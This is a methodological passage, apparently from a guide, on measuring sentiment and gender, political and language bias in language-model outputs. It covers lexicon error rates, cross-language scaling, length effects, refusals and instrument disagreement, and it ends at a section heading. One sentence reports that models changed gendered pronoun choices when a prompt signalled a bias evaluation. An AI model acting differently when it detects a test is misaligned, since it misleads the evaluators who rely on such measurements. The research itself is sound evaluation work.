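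Descriptions of politicians often include political labels. In the English part of the politicians study, the words most typical of descriptions of men included *bolshevik*, *capitalist* and *fascist*, so the sentiment scores for men depend partly on how raters feel about capitalism. A lexicon translated from English keeps the feelings of its English-speaking raters, and one made by a language model includes the model's biases.

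Lexica can also make more errors for one group than another, even without any political words. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) used more than a million posts from TalkLife, a website where people share how they feel and tag each post with their mood. The study compared these tags with the output of dictionaries, trained classifiers and language models. All three kinds of tool more often misclassified positive posts as negative, or the reverse, when the posts were by men.

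Human annotators also make more errors on men's texts. In a separate set of 1,001 descriptions of emotional events, 27.8% of their emotion labels were wrong for men's texts, compared with 23.6% for women's. None of the tools had information about the writer's gender, so the difference must come from how men and women write.

Smirnov and colleagues calculate how large a false difference this can produce. If a tool misses a share e of women's emotional posts and a larger share e + d of men's, women will appear more emotional by a factor of (1 - e) / (1 - e - d), even if both groups express emotion equally often. With e = 0.30 and d = 0.06, the factor is 0.70/0.64, so women appear about 9% more emotional. The false difference was above 10% in 48% of the combinations of tool and mood they examined.

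These results concern the writer of a text, while studies of language models usually concern the person described, but the mechanism is similar. If a model uses different vocabulary for women and men and the lexicon covers one vocabulary better, the error rates will differ, as in the invented Spanish example. Ignoring the name doesn't prevent this.

The better argument for lexica is that anyone can inspect their biases. A reader who suspects that *conservative* has an unfair score can look it up, change it and recalculate the results. A researcher can also report scores with and without political labels, or ask speakers from different parties to rate those words. With a classifier or a judge, a researcher can only try different inputs and see how the scores change.

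### Choosing an instrument

Speakers' labels are usually the best measure of affect for single words. Existing lexica are mainly useful for finding words that speakers should look at again.

A language-model judge will usually score free text better than a lexicon, but the researcher should confirm this by scoring the labelled sample with the best available lexicon and with two judges from different developers, neither related to the models under study. The judges should see an invented name in place of the real one. The researcher can also give them about 100 passages twice, with a different name each time, and count how often the label changes.

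The best instrument is the one whose errors least distort the planned comparison, even if another is more accurate overall. In the Spanish example, the lexicon's unequal recall produced a false gap of five points between men and women, so it could not support a finding of a gap that size. A less accurate instrument with equal recall for both groups would be preferable. If a lexicon and a judge do about equally well, the lexicon is the better choice, because other people can still repeat the calculation after the judge's developer has withdrawn the model.

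If no speaker of a language is available to label a sample, the researcher should leave that language out or describe its scores as unchecked. The researcher should also choose the instrument before analysing the scores by gender, party or language, for the reason Chan and colleagues give. If the lexicon and the judge then show gaps in opposite directions, the researcher should read the passages where they disagree most, because averaging the two scores would hide the disagreement.

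## Comparing scores between languages

Suppose a model's descriptions of ministers average +0.35 in Spanish and +0.13 in Chinese. The model may be warmer in Spanish, but the gap could also appear because Spanish speakers rated equivalent words higher, because the Spanish lexicon covers more of the words in the text, or because the two lexica contain different errors. All these explanations remain possible even if each lexicon's scores agree well with the judgments of speakers of its language, because that check only compares texts within one language.

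### How positive the rated words are

The largest set of ratings for comparing languages comes from Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*. They took the most frequent words from 24 collections of text in ten languages, about 10,000 words per language. Native speakers rated how each word made them feel, from 1 (saddest) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (happiest), with 50 ratings per word. In all 24 collections the median word scored above 5. Boucher and Osgood had predicted a similar pattern in 1969 and called it the Pollyanna hypothesis.

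Spanish words had the highest average rating and Chinese words the lowest, and the order is the same for books alone. Part of the gap could reflect the kind of text, because the Chinese words came only from books, whereas the Spanish ones also came from Twitter and web pages. The first column of figures below gives the average rating of the most common words in Google's collection of books, taken from the lines that Dodds and colleagues fitted to ratings against frequency rank.

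| Language | Commonest words in books | Chinese average (5.21) converted to this language's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5.90 | 5.93 |
| English | 5.62 | 5.56 |
| French | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| German | 5.45 | 5.52 |
| Russian | 5.35 | 5.46 |

The last column depends on a second comparison. For each pair of languages, Dodds and colleagues ran words through Google Translate and back, and kept those that came back unchanged and were on both lists. They then fitted a line linking the two sets of ratings. For Spanish and Chinese it is

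Spanish rating = 1.58 × Chinese rating - 2.30

If Chinese speakers rate a word at 5.5, Spanish speakers typically rate its translation at about 6.4. Converting the Chinese average for books gives 5.93, almost exactly the Spanish average, and the converted averages for the other languages are also within about 0.1 of it. The conversion is rough because the lines were fitted to words from all the collections, not only books. But it suggests that Spanish books seem happier than Chinese ones mainly because Spanish speakers rate equivalent words higher, rather than because Spanish books contain more pleasant words.

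Converted to a scale from -1 to 1, ratings of 5.5 and 6.4 become +0.13 and +0.35, the two scores in the opening example. A faithful translation from Chinese into Spanish could produce the entire difference between them.

We can't tell from the ratings why speakers of different languages rate words differently. Spanish speakers may feel more warmth at the word for *friend*, or they may choose the ends of a scale more readily. Mexicans rated the Spanish words and Egyptians the Arabic ones, so a lexicon with ratings from Spain, for example, might give different scores.

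Ratings of translated words correlated at 0.73 to 0.89 across all pairs of languages, and at 0.79 for Spanish and Chinese. These correlations can hide differences in scale, because a correlation stays the same if one set of ratings is uniformly higher or more spread out. Buechel and colleagues also used correlations to test their lexica for 91 languages, so their results support ranking words within a language but don't show that a score of 6 means the same in two languages.

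Fixed cut-offs cause a further distortion. To get a clearer signal from novels, Dodds and colleagues ignored all words rated between 3 and 7. By the formula above, a Spanish word rated 7 corresponds to a Chinese word rated about 5.9, and a Spanish word rated 3 to one rated about 3.4. The same cut-offs would therefore remove many more of the positive words from a Chinese text than from its Spanish translation, but only slightly more of the negative ones. Cutting at the same percentile in each language, such as the top and bottom fifth of the vocabulary, avoids this.

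### The dispute over the ratings

Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer objected in 2015 that the survey might have produced the positivity. Participants answered by clicking on cartoon faces, and an earlier study had found that people see a face without a smile as slightly negative. Someone who thought a word was neutral might therefore have clicked on a slightly happier face. As evidence, they pointed to function words, the small grammatical words that should be neutral but tended to get positive ratings.

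Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2015), in *Reply to Garcia et al*, answered that their critics' list of function words included *greatest* (7.26) and *worst* (2.10), which are not neutral. *The* scored 4.98 and *of* 4.94, so the faces on the rating scale had not pushed up the scores of neutral words. Dodds and colleagues also compared their English ratings with Warriner's, and the medians for words in both lists differed by only 0.07.

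The reply is convincing for English, the only language its evidence covers. A bias that was the same in all ten languages wouldn't change their order, but a difference in how Mexicans and Chinese people read the faces would, and neither side tested for one.

Short lexica contain mostly common words, so it matters whether common words are more positive than rare ones. Garcia and colleagues found a clearer trend than the original study by Dodds and colleagues had. Dodds and colleagues replied that Garcia's group had matched a merged word list to a collection it didn't fit, so that *lolz* and *bieber* turned up among words from books. In the original fits, the average rating of English words in books falls by 0.15 from the most common word to the 5,000th. It falls by nearly 0.5 in Korean film subtitles and rises slightly in Russian books. A lexicon restricted to common words will therefore be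 a little too positive in some languages and not in others.

### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is the condition that equal scores mean the same amount of the measured thing in every group or language. Survey researchers worry about it when they compare countries, since people in two countries can feel the same about a government and still choose different answers. Suppose that the score in each language is related to the true favourableness of a text by a line:

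score = a + b × favourableness

If a and b are the same in both languages, a researcher can compare the scores directly. If only b is the same, the researcher can compare differences but not levels, so a gap of 0.1 between two politicians represents the same difference in affect in both languages. If b also differs, the researcher can compare only the direction of a gap.

Scores from the Spanish and Chinese word ratings are not directly comparable. A difference of 0.5 between two Chinese texts corresponds to about 0.8 between their Spanish translations. Converting both lexica to a scale from -1 to 1 doesn't fix this, because it changes the units but not how people used the original rating scales.

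### How lexicon errors change the result

Unequal errors break invariance even if people in both countries rate words identically. Let p be the true share of negative words, R the lexicon's recall and F its false-positive rate. The lexicon marks a share R of the negative words and a share F of all the others, so

measured share = R × p + F × (1 - p) = F + (R - F) × p

This is the same kind of line as before, with F in place of a and R - F in place of b. In the following invented example, 30% of the words a model uses are negative in both languages:

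| | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| False-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Negative words marked negative, per 100 words | 24 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Other words marked negative, per 100 words | 7 of 70 | 3.5 of 70 |
| Measured negative share | 31% | 18.5% |

The model looks much harsher in Spanish, although its vocabulary is the same. Scores from the Chinese lexicon look more favourable because it misses half of the insults.

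Solving the formula for p gives the correction:

true share = (measured share - F) / (R - F)

The formula gives (0.31 - 0.10)/0.70 = 0.30 for Spanish and (0.185 - 0.05)/0.45 = 0.30 for Chinese. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of R and F. If speakers labelled 100 negative Chinese words, a recall of 0.50 has a margin of error of about 0.10. The corrected share is 25% with a recall of 0.60 and 39% with a recall of 0.40. The corrected share can even be negative if the measured share is below the false-positive rate, which usually means that the error rates came from different material. When R and F are nearly equal, the lexicon flags negative words about as often as other words, and no formula can correct the scores.

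Suppose 25% of the words for women and 35% of the words for men are negative in both languages. The Spanish lexicon gives 27.5% and 34.5%, a gap of 7 points, and the Chinese lexicon gives 16.25% and 20.75%, a gap of 4.5 points. Subtracting one group's score from the other's removes the false-positive rate F, so differences within a language are safer to use than raw scores. But each lexicon still multiplies the true gap of 10 points by its recall minus its false-positive rate, R - F. The two gaps can be compared only after dividing them by this factor, which is 0.70 for Spanish and 0.45 for Chinese. Even the direction of a gap is reliable only if the lexicon's error rates are the same for men and women, which has to be checked on a labelled sample.

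Low coverage shrinks measured gaps in the same way when the program counts missing words as not negative. If half of the Spanish lexicon's entries went missing at random, its recall would fall to 0.40 and its false-positive rate to 0.05, and the 10-point gap would be measured as 3.5 points. This problem is especially likely in languages with many word forms, such as Czech.

### Language and lexicon in the politicians study

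In their study of politicians, Stańczak and colleagues merged a separate set of lexica for each language. The lexicon therefore changes whenever the language does, and their analysis can't separate the two effects, so the whole difference in results is attributed to language. With multilingual BERT, for example, 48% of the distinctive adjectives for men are positive in Spanish and 25% in Russian. The model may use kinder words in Spanish, the Spanish lexicon may label more words positive, or both.

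The gender gaps themselves are more reliable, but their sizes aren't. The gap in negative words was 9.9 points in English, against men, and 5.5 points in French, against women. If the English lexicon had the error rates of the Spanish example above and the French lexicon those of the Chinese one, the true gaps would be 14 and 12 points, making the English gap only slightly larger than the French one instead of nearly twice as large. Those error rates are hypothetical, and the study didn't measure the real ones.

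Researchers could run a fairly easy test by taking a few hundred adjectives with clear translations into all seven languages and scoring each language's set with its own lexicon. If the Spanish set scores as more positive than the Russian one, the lexica account for at least that much of the difference between the two languages' scores.

### The same people on Wikipedia

In *Building Sentiment Lexicons for All Major Languages*, Chen and Skiena (2014) used their lexica to score the Wikipedia pages of 2,000 prominent historical figures in the 30 languages for which they had the largest lexica. Each page's score was the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, divided by the sum of the two. For every pair of languages, they then calculated how similarly the scores ordered the same people.

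The rank correlations were all positive but averaged only 0.28, with a low of 0.14. The word lists looked far better when tested alone, giving the same polarity as published lexica for 94% to 97% of the shared words in Arabic, German and Chinese, but only 72% in Italian and 56% in Japanese.

The low correlation may partly reflect real differences between the pages, which aren't translations of one another. Editors in two countries may choose different facts about the same general, and the test can't distinguish these differences from errors in the lexica. As expected, Steven Spielberg and Leonardo da Vinci scored consistently positive, and Hitler and Osama bin Laden consistently negative. A lexicon may be able to separate an admired film director from a dictator in every language but not to rank two ordinary ministers.

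Chen and Skiena didn't compare raw scores, because the balance of positive and negative words differs between their lists:

| Language | Words in the list | Share that are positive |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4,376 | 32% |
| Chinese | 3,828 | 34% |
| French | 4,653 | 35% |
| Spanish | 4,275 | 36% |
| Hindi | 3,640 | 39% |
| Arabic | 2,794 | 41% |
| Russian | 2,914 | 43% |
| Chuvash | 17 | 76% |

The shorter lists tend to have a larger share of positive words. Chen and Skiena suspect that many negative words depend on cultural nuance and don't translate well, so fewer of them end up in the lists. If so, text in languages with fewer resources will tend to score as more positive. The politicians study used these lists as one of its sources in every language except English.

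To compare scores between languages, Chen and Skiena converted each person's score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average score for pages in that language. The conversion doesn't affect the figure of 0.28, which depends only on ranks, but it helps researchers show one person's scores in many languages side by side.

### Translated dictionaries

Many comparative studies translate one good English dictionary into every language they need. Proksch, Lowe and colleagues (2019), in *Multilingual Sentiment Analysis*, did this with the Lexicoder dictionary, which was designed for political news, to measure conflict in parliamentary speeches. They concluded that automatic translation gives valid results, and their scores showed the expected divide between government and opposition in different parliaments. But that divide compares speakers within one parliament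 and one language, so it doesn't show that a score means the same in one country as in another.

The agreement with human coders may also be weaker than it first seemed. Nikolova and Navarretta (2024), in *Evaluating Word Expansion for Multilingual Sentiment Analysis of Parliamentary Speech*, tested the translated dictionary on 300 hand-coded excerpts from each of the Danish and Bulgarian parliaments:

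| Correlation with hand coding | Danish | Bulgarian |
|---|---|---|
| Translated dictionary, as Proksch and colleagues reported | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Same dictionary in the retest | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Same dictionary, with words reduced to their dictionary forms | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Chen and Skiena's lists, with words reduced to their dictionary forms | 0.33 | 0.37 |

Nikolova and Navarretta suggest that the drop may come from the difference between original and translated speeches, or from the quality of the hand coding. One person coded all the excerpts, and a second person coded a third of them. A correlation of 0.4 is weak evidence that the score for any single speech is right, but averages over many speeches can still be useful.

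The last three rows also show how a technical choice can create a difference between languages. Reducing words to their dictionary forms hardly changed the Danish result but clearly improved the Bulgarian one, because Bulgarian words have more forms. The dictionary did equally well in both languages before this step and seemed better in Bulgarian afterwards. Even that advantage is doubtful, because the two coders agreed less about the Danish excerpts than about the Bulgarian ones (a kappa of 0.66 against 0.78), and noisier labels lower the correlation for any dictionary.

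The other method in their study, which builds a new lexicon from the speeches themselves, did best in Danish at 0.47 and reached only 0.36 in Bulgarian. The best method may therefore vary by language, so a researcher who wants the most accurate lexicon in each may end up with a different instrument for every language.

### What other instruments find

Some researchers ask models for ratings instead of using lexica. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 39 questions about the leaders of 197 countries. The questions were adapted from opinion polls and included, for example, whether the model approves of a leader's handling of the economy. They asked in English and in Mandarin, and offered four answers from strong disapproval to strong approval. The FavScore is the average answer, rescaled to run from -1 to 1.

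The table gives the change in the average score from English to Mandarin for authoritarian and democratic leaders, and then the lead that democratic leaders had in each language. The figures come from the averages that the paper reports for each model:

| Model | Change, authoritarian leaders | Change, democratic leaders | Democratic lead, English | Democratic lead, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
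| GPT-4o | +0.03 | -0.02 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.19 | +0.14 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.09 | +0.02 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.20 | +0.21 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Grok 3 Beta | +0.04 | +0.05 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.13 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.17 | +0.09 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Ministral-8B | +0.48 | +0.34 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

All eight models rated authoritarian leaders more highly in Mandarin. Gemini's scores for democratic leaders rose just as much, so it answered more favourably about both groups. DeepSeek's scores rose only for authoritarian leaders. On average, scores rose by 0.17 for authoritarian leaders and 0.10 for democratic leaders, so more than half of the increase for authoritarian leaders applied to both groups. Claude and Grok often refused to answer, which makes their scores less reliable.

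The democratic lead narrowed in six of the eight models, which is better evidence of a political difference than the raw scores. But the lead could also shrink because Chinese ratings use less of the scale. In the word ratings by Dodds and colleagues, Chinese scores cover about two thirds of the range of English ones, and the average lead here also fell to about two thirds of its size, from 0.17 to 0.11. That explanation doesn't fit the individual models, though, since the lead didn't shrink for Gemini or Grok and fell by three quarters for DeepSeek.

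In another test in the same paper, the researchers avoided rating scales by asking each model to name a role model for each of 222 nationalities. A model then classified the political figures among the answers as democratic or authoritarian. The authoritarian share was 36% in English and 42% in Mandarin, and it was higher in Mandarin for every model except Ministral. A name refers to the same person in either language, so this result is less likely to come from differences in how the models use a scale. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

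Buyl and colleagues dealt with the scale problem by subtracting averages. After a model described a political figure, they showed the description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. They also tagged each figure with the causes the person supported or opposed. They then subtracted each tag's average from the ratings, then each language's average.

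Suppose, as an invented example, that models rate human-rights advocates at 0.80 in Spanish and 0.60 in Chinese, and supporters of centralised government at 0.60 in Spanish and 0.56 in Chinese. The raw ratings are higher in Spanish for both groups. Subtracting each group's average (0.70 and 0.58) leaves +0.10 and +0.02 for Spanish and -0.10 and -0.02 for Chinese. Subtracting each language's average from these results gives +0.04 and -0.04 for Spanish, and -0.04 and +0.04 for Chinese. The adjusted ratings are therefore relatively higher for human-rights advocates in Spanish and for supporters of centralised government in Chinese.

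With this method, models prompted in Chinese gave relatively higher ratings to people who support China, and models prompted in Russian to people who support Russia or the Soviet Union. The patterns in English, French and Spanish were similar to one another, with relatively high ratings for people associated with equality, peace and human rights. These differences are relative, because the subtraction would have removed any tendency to be kinder about everyone in one language, such as Spanish, along with any difference in how the models used the scale. The subtraction does not correct for differences in spread. Because the same model wrote and rated each text in the same language, a bias in how it rated texts could also be mistaken for a bias in how it wrote them.

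Automatic sentiment scores are least dependable on the subjects people care about most. In the master's thesis *Generative AI*, Ibrahim (2025) asked six models ten questions in English and Arabic. An automatic sentiment service scored the English answers as more positive or mixed and the Arabic answers as more neutral. Bilingual readers saw a similar pattern on ordinary questions but disagreed with the automatic scores on sensitive political ones.

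### Designs that allow a comparison

Parallel texts are the most direct way to measure how much of a gap between languages comes from the lexica. A researcher could take 200 passages that the model wrote, half in Spanish and half in Chinese, have people translate each into the other language, and score both versions. The content is the same in each pair, so an average difference must come from the lexica or the translation. If the Spanish versions score 0.18 higher on average, only 0.04 of the 0.22 gap in the opening example is left to attribute to the model. Fitting a line through the pairs, as Dodds and colleagues did with words, also corrects for a difference in the spread of scores.

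Translating in both directions matters because translators may soften or strengthen a text, and one-way translation would confine that effect to one language. Bilingual readers can check for this by judging which version of each pair sounds warmer. Their judgement is also the best evidence when the lexica disagree, although some people react less strongly to words in a language they learned later.

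A neutral baseline in each language is cheaper. The control with 50 invented names for the same facts can supply one, if the researcher runs it in both languages. Suppose the results are:

| | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Real minister | +0.35 | +0.13 |
| Average of invented ministers | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| Standard deviation of invented ministers | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Real minister's distance from the average, in standard deviations | 0.5 | 2.0 |

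The raw score is higher in Spanish, but the model singles out the real minister for praise more clearly in Chinese. Subtracting the baseline removes both the lexicon's general level and the polite tone that a language or a model uses for everybody, so the result can't show whether the model is warmer in Spanish overall. Dividing by the standard deviation also assumes that the invented ministers' descriptions vary equally in true warmth in both languages, so it's worth reporting the undivided differences too.

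Researchers comparing groups should first calculate the gap between them in each language, then compare the gaps across languages. If the error rates are similar for both groups, researchers can report the direction of each gap as it is. They should divide its size by R - F and give a range that reflects the uncertainty in R and F. If the ranges for two languages overlap heavily, they shouldn't rank the languages by the size of their gaps.

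Using one instrument for every language would avoid differences between lexica. *The ParlaSent Multilingual Training Dataset for Sentiment Identification in Parliamentary Proceedings* (2023) introduces a single model for political texts that performs well even in languages missing from its sentiment training. Its accuracy may still vary between languages, so each language needs its own labelled sample.

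Another option is to translate every answer into English and score it with an English lexicon. *No Longer Lost in Translation* compared machine and human translations of European Parliament debates, and its evidence supports using Google Translate with methods that ignore word order. Averaging lexicon scores is such a method, but the tests concerned word counts and topics, not tone. A translator that turns cautious Chinese compliments into enthusiastic English ones would raise the Chinese scores. The parallel passages can also be used to test for this. If their Chinese and Spanish versions are machine-translated into English, the two sets should get the same average score.

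## Comparing scores between models

When two models answer in the same language, a researcher can score both with the same lexicon, which avoids most of the problems of comparing languages. But models differ in how much they write, how they phrase things and how often they decline to answer. Each of these differences can change a score even when the models describe a person equally favourably.

### Length

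Suppose two models each describe a minister with six words that the lexicon scores at +0.5, and the lexicon contains none of their other words. One answer has 60 words and the other has 150. Averaged over all words, the short answer scores 3/60 = 0.05 and the long one 3/150 = 0.02. The short answer looks two and a half times as favourable, although both use six equally positive words. Averaging only over the words in the lexicon gives +0.5 for both.

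VADER, the rule-based scorer, has the opposite problem. It adds up the values of the listed words, adjusts for features such as negation, and converts the sum s to

score = s / √(s² + 15)

One *good* (1.9) gives a score of 0.44, two give 0.70 and five give 0.93. A model that writes five mildly positive paragraphs therefore scores higher than one that writes a single paragraph, and almost any long, polite answer scores close to 1. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging reduces this effect of length, although long sentences still get more extreme scores than short ones.

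Text length can affect sentiment scores more than anything else does. Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021), in *Four best practices for measuring news sentiment using ‘off-the-shelf’ dictionaries*, found that the main factor behind their 37 sentiment scores for 2.2 million *New York Times* articles correlated at -0.93 with article length. Dividing by length didn't always remove this effect. The length-adjusted score for positive words in the NRC emotion lexicon still tended to be lower in longer articles (a correlation of -0.23).

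The simplest remedy is to ask every model for answers of the same length, such as 100 words. The researcher should then check whether longer answers from the same model still score differently from shorter ones.

### Refusals and evasive answers

Suppose model A answers 45% of prompts, with an average score of 0.30, and refuses the rest. Model B answers every prompt and scores 0.20 each time. If refusals count as zero, model A averages 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.135 and falls below model B. If the researcher drops the refusals, model A is ahead, 0.30 to 0.20.

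Neither figure is a fair comparison if model A refuses to discuss the more controversial people. Suppose that model B's 0.20 is instead an average of 0.42 for the people model A agreed to describe and 0.02 for the others. The possible comparisons are then:

| Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts, with refusals as zero | 0.135 | 0.20 |
| Each model's own answers | 0.30 | 0.20 |
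| Only people whom both models described | 0.30 | 0.42 |

The last row compares like with like, but it covers only 45% of the people. A researcher should report it together with each model's refusal rate, because the refusals are themselves a finding. An example with 55% of prompts unanswered is plausible, since Chetvergov and colleagues found rates of generic answers from 0.2% to 55% across their 19 models.

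Refusals rarely score exactly zero either, because they often contain polite words such as *happy*, so the researcher has to identify them before scoring.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) identifies refusals among 14 models' answers to Buyl and colleagues' "Tell me about" prompt, covering 2,371 political figures in six languages. It distinguishes three kinds: error messages from the provider's filter, canned refusals repeated word for word in reply to many different prompts, and refusals that the model wrote itself. To find the last kind, the researchers gave another model each answer and the person's Wikipedia page, and asked whether the answer broadly matched the page, didn't match it, or was a refusal. Of 156,486 answers, 3.3% were refusals. Another 8.8% didn't match the page, and the researchers excluded them as unreliable.

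Refusals averaged 3.3%, but some models refused far more often when asked about figures from their provider's own country, so dropping refusals leaves the models scored on different sets of people. This matters for rankings.

Omissions are harder to detect than refusals. Noels and colleagues give the example of an answer about Joseph Stalin that leaves out accusations of genocide. Such an answer contains fewer negative words, so a lexicon scores it as more favourable. To find omissions, they treated a crime or achievement as expected if enough models mentioned it, and looked for answers that left it out. This catches omissions by one model but misses anything that most models leave out.

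### The tone of an assistant

Chat models often sound more positive than people. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared how people and models use the dialect. The human texts were 272 transcribed interviews with native speakers and a large sample of tweets. They asked three models to write similar interviews and tweets, and scored every sentence with VADER. The table shows the average scores and the average length of a sentence in the interviews, calculated from the totals in the paper:

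| Source | Average VADER score | Characters per sentence in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.135 | 60 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.146 | 68 |
| Llama 3 | 0.160 | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.260 | 92 |

The last model appears as GPT-4o in the results but as the smaller GPT-4o-mini in the methods section. Its average score is nearly twice the human average, while the other two models score close to humans. Because the cheerful tone varies by model, a researcher can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every chat model's score.

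The two columns give the same ranking, which suggests sentence length explains part of the gap. If the score grew in proportion to length, human sentences of 92 characters would average about 0.21, so length could account for a little over half of the difference between people and GPT-4o-mini. This is a rough estimate because it assumes the averages mainly reflect the interviews, not the tweets.

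The higher scores didn't mean better portrayals. The models' invented speakers often grew up with an absent father, among gangs and poverty, and escaped through basketball or the army. Dunlap and McCoy conclude that the models expressed stereotypes in a very positive manner, which they think risks melodrama. Ranking the models by average sentiment would put the one with the most upbeat version of these stories first.

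For descriptions of politicians, a baseline of invented ministers corrects for a model's usual tone, just as it does for a language's. If one model scores 0.40 for invented ministers and 0.35 for a real one, and another scores 0.10 and 0.15, the first model is less favourable to the real minister, because its score is 0.05 below its baseline and the second model's is 0.05 above.

### When the measures disagree

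In *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) introduced one of the first large tests of bias in free text. They took 23,679 sentences from English Wikipedia, kept the first six to nine words of each, and had language models, including GPT-2, continue them. To compare genders, they used 3,204 openings about named American film actors, such as "Anthony Tyler Quinn is an American actor who". Using a single profession kept differences between jobs from affecting the result. They also replaced the names with "Person" before scoring.

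They scored the results with several instruments, which gave different answers about gender:

- VADER favoured women slightly. Averaged over all the models and the original Wikipedia sentences, 6.9% of the texts about men were negative and 4.7% of those about women.
- A classifier for regard favoured men in GPT-2's texts. It rated 33% of the texts about women negative and 28% of those about men.
- A valence lexicon made with Buechel and colleagues' method also favoured men in GPT-2's texts, which were positive 7.7 percentage points more often for men than for women.

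VADER and the valence lexicon are both meant to measure how pleasant words are, so differences between tone and regard can't explain all of the disagreement. Errors are a likely cause. Crowd workers labelled 1,960 of the texts, and VADER detected only 53% of those they labelled negative. Of the texts VADER labelled negative, the workers agreed on fewer than half. Errors of that size could easily hide or create a two-point gap. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that BOLD's results are also limited to English and to Wikipedia-style sentences.

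Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, varied the settings of such tests one at a time. They divided the average score for women by the average for men, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. A VADER ratio above 1 favours women, while a toxicity ratio above 1 means that the texts about women are more toxic. These are some of their results for GPT-3. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks words, and the length is in tokens:

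| Openings | Temperature, length | VADER | Toxicity (Detoxify) | Toxicity (Perspective) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 1.0, 10 | 1.25 | 1.83 | 0.85 |
| BOLD | 0.6, 30 | 1.27 | 1.61 | 0.83 |
| Short templates | 1.0, 10 | 0.98 | 1.22 | 1.30 |
| Short templates | 0.6, 30 | 1.07 | 1.88 | 1.36 |

With BOLD's openings, the two toxicity tools give opposite results on which gender gets the more toxic texts. VADER scores are clearly more positive for women with BOLD's openings but differ little between genders with the short templates, such as "The woman is the most". In GPT-2, the toxicity ratio for BOLD's openings rose from 1.07 at a length of 10 tokens to 1.43 at 50, while the sentiment ratio hardly changed.

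Akyürek and colleagues also report that VADER and a DistilBERT classifier gave GPT-2 ratios on opposite sides of 1 (1.03 and 0.94). But the DistilBERT version they link to was trained on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset with no sentiment labels, so its scores may have little to do with sentiment. Ratios are also a poor choice for valence, which can be close to zero. Averages of 0.04 and 0.02 differ negligibly but have a ratio of 2, so subtracting one average from the other is safer.

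GPT-2 and GPT-3 are very old models, but the disagreement between instruments persists with newer ones. Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025), in *AccessEval*, tested 21 models on 234 ordinary questions, such as how parents can support their children's education at home. Each question also had nine versions that mentioned a type of disability. They scored the answers with VADER, a regard classifier and a language-model judge, which rated qualities such as accuracy and completeness. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the answer to the disability version scored at least 5% worse, so lower is better:

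| Model | VADER | Regard | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 50.0 | 61.3 | 41.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.3 | 56.4 | 29.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.7 | 51.9 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.1 | 46.6 | 34.0 |

Phi-4 ranked best of the 21 models on VADER and worst on regard. Claude ranked second worst on VADER but third best according to the judge. Across all 21 models, VADER and regard scores correlate at about -0.17, so a model's rank on one barely predicts its rank on the other. The judge's disagreement with VADER is less surprising, because the judge scored the quality of the advice rather than its tone.

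Part of the disagreement may be noise. Even if mentioning a disability made no difference, the score would fall by 5% or more in a little under half of the pairs by chance. The VADER figures are all between 50% and 62%, so the models at the lower end may show no effect, and their order means little.

### Prompts and sampling

The choice of prompt can change how models rank even when the instrument stays the same. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave three small models the same questions in several formats. In one story, a girl asks to move up to advanced maths and a boy is scared of failing. Asked who is bad at maths, Gemma chose "undetermined" from a list of options. It strongly disagreed with the statement that the boy is bad at maths, but when it could answer freely it wrote "The boy." In some cases,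 the format also changed how the models ranked on measured bias.

A model's output may also change when the prompt looks like a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models changed which gendered pronouns they preferred when the prompt clearly signalled an evaluation of gender bias. Counting the model's choices exaggerated small shifts compared with measuring the probability of each pronoun. For example, if the probability of *she* rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the top choice changes. Cut-offs exaggerate small differences in lexicon scores in the same way. BOLD counted a text as positive if its VADER score was at least 0.5, so a text whose only sentiment word was *good* (0.44) was neutral, and one whose only sentiment word was *great* (0.62) was positive. Average scores are more stable than counts of positive texts.

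Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, measured how much the prompt affects models' responses. Eight models responded to 200 stereotyped statements through 401 prompt templates, giving 641,600 responses. Three rewordings of a question produced inconsistent choices in 10.5% of cases, compared with 6.3% when the same question was asked three times, so most of the inconsistency came from randomness in the models. Changing the type of task had larger effects than rewording and reversed the order of 9 of the 28 pairs of models.

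In simulated studies with a fixed number of responses, taking all the responses from one template gave scores that were off by 10.6 points on average and put 20.6% of the pairs of models in the wrong order. Spreading the same number of responses at random over all the templates reduced these figures to 1.9 points and 4.8%. Deliberately balancing the responses across templates ranked the models no better than random spreading.

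In a lexicon study, sending ten neutral prompts once each seems better than sending one prompt ten times. Every model should get the same prompts, people, requested length and temperature, and the researcher should publish all of these. A system prompt can change a model's tone, so it should also be the same for all models, or absent.

### Coverage and several lexica

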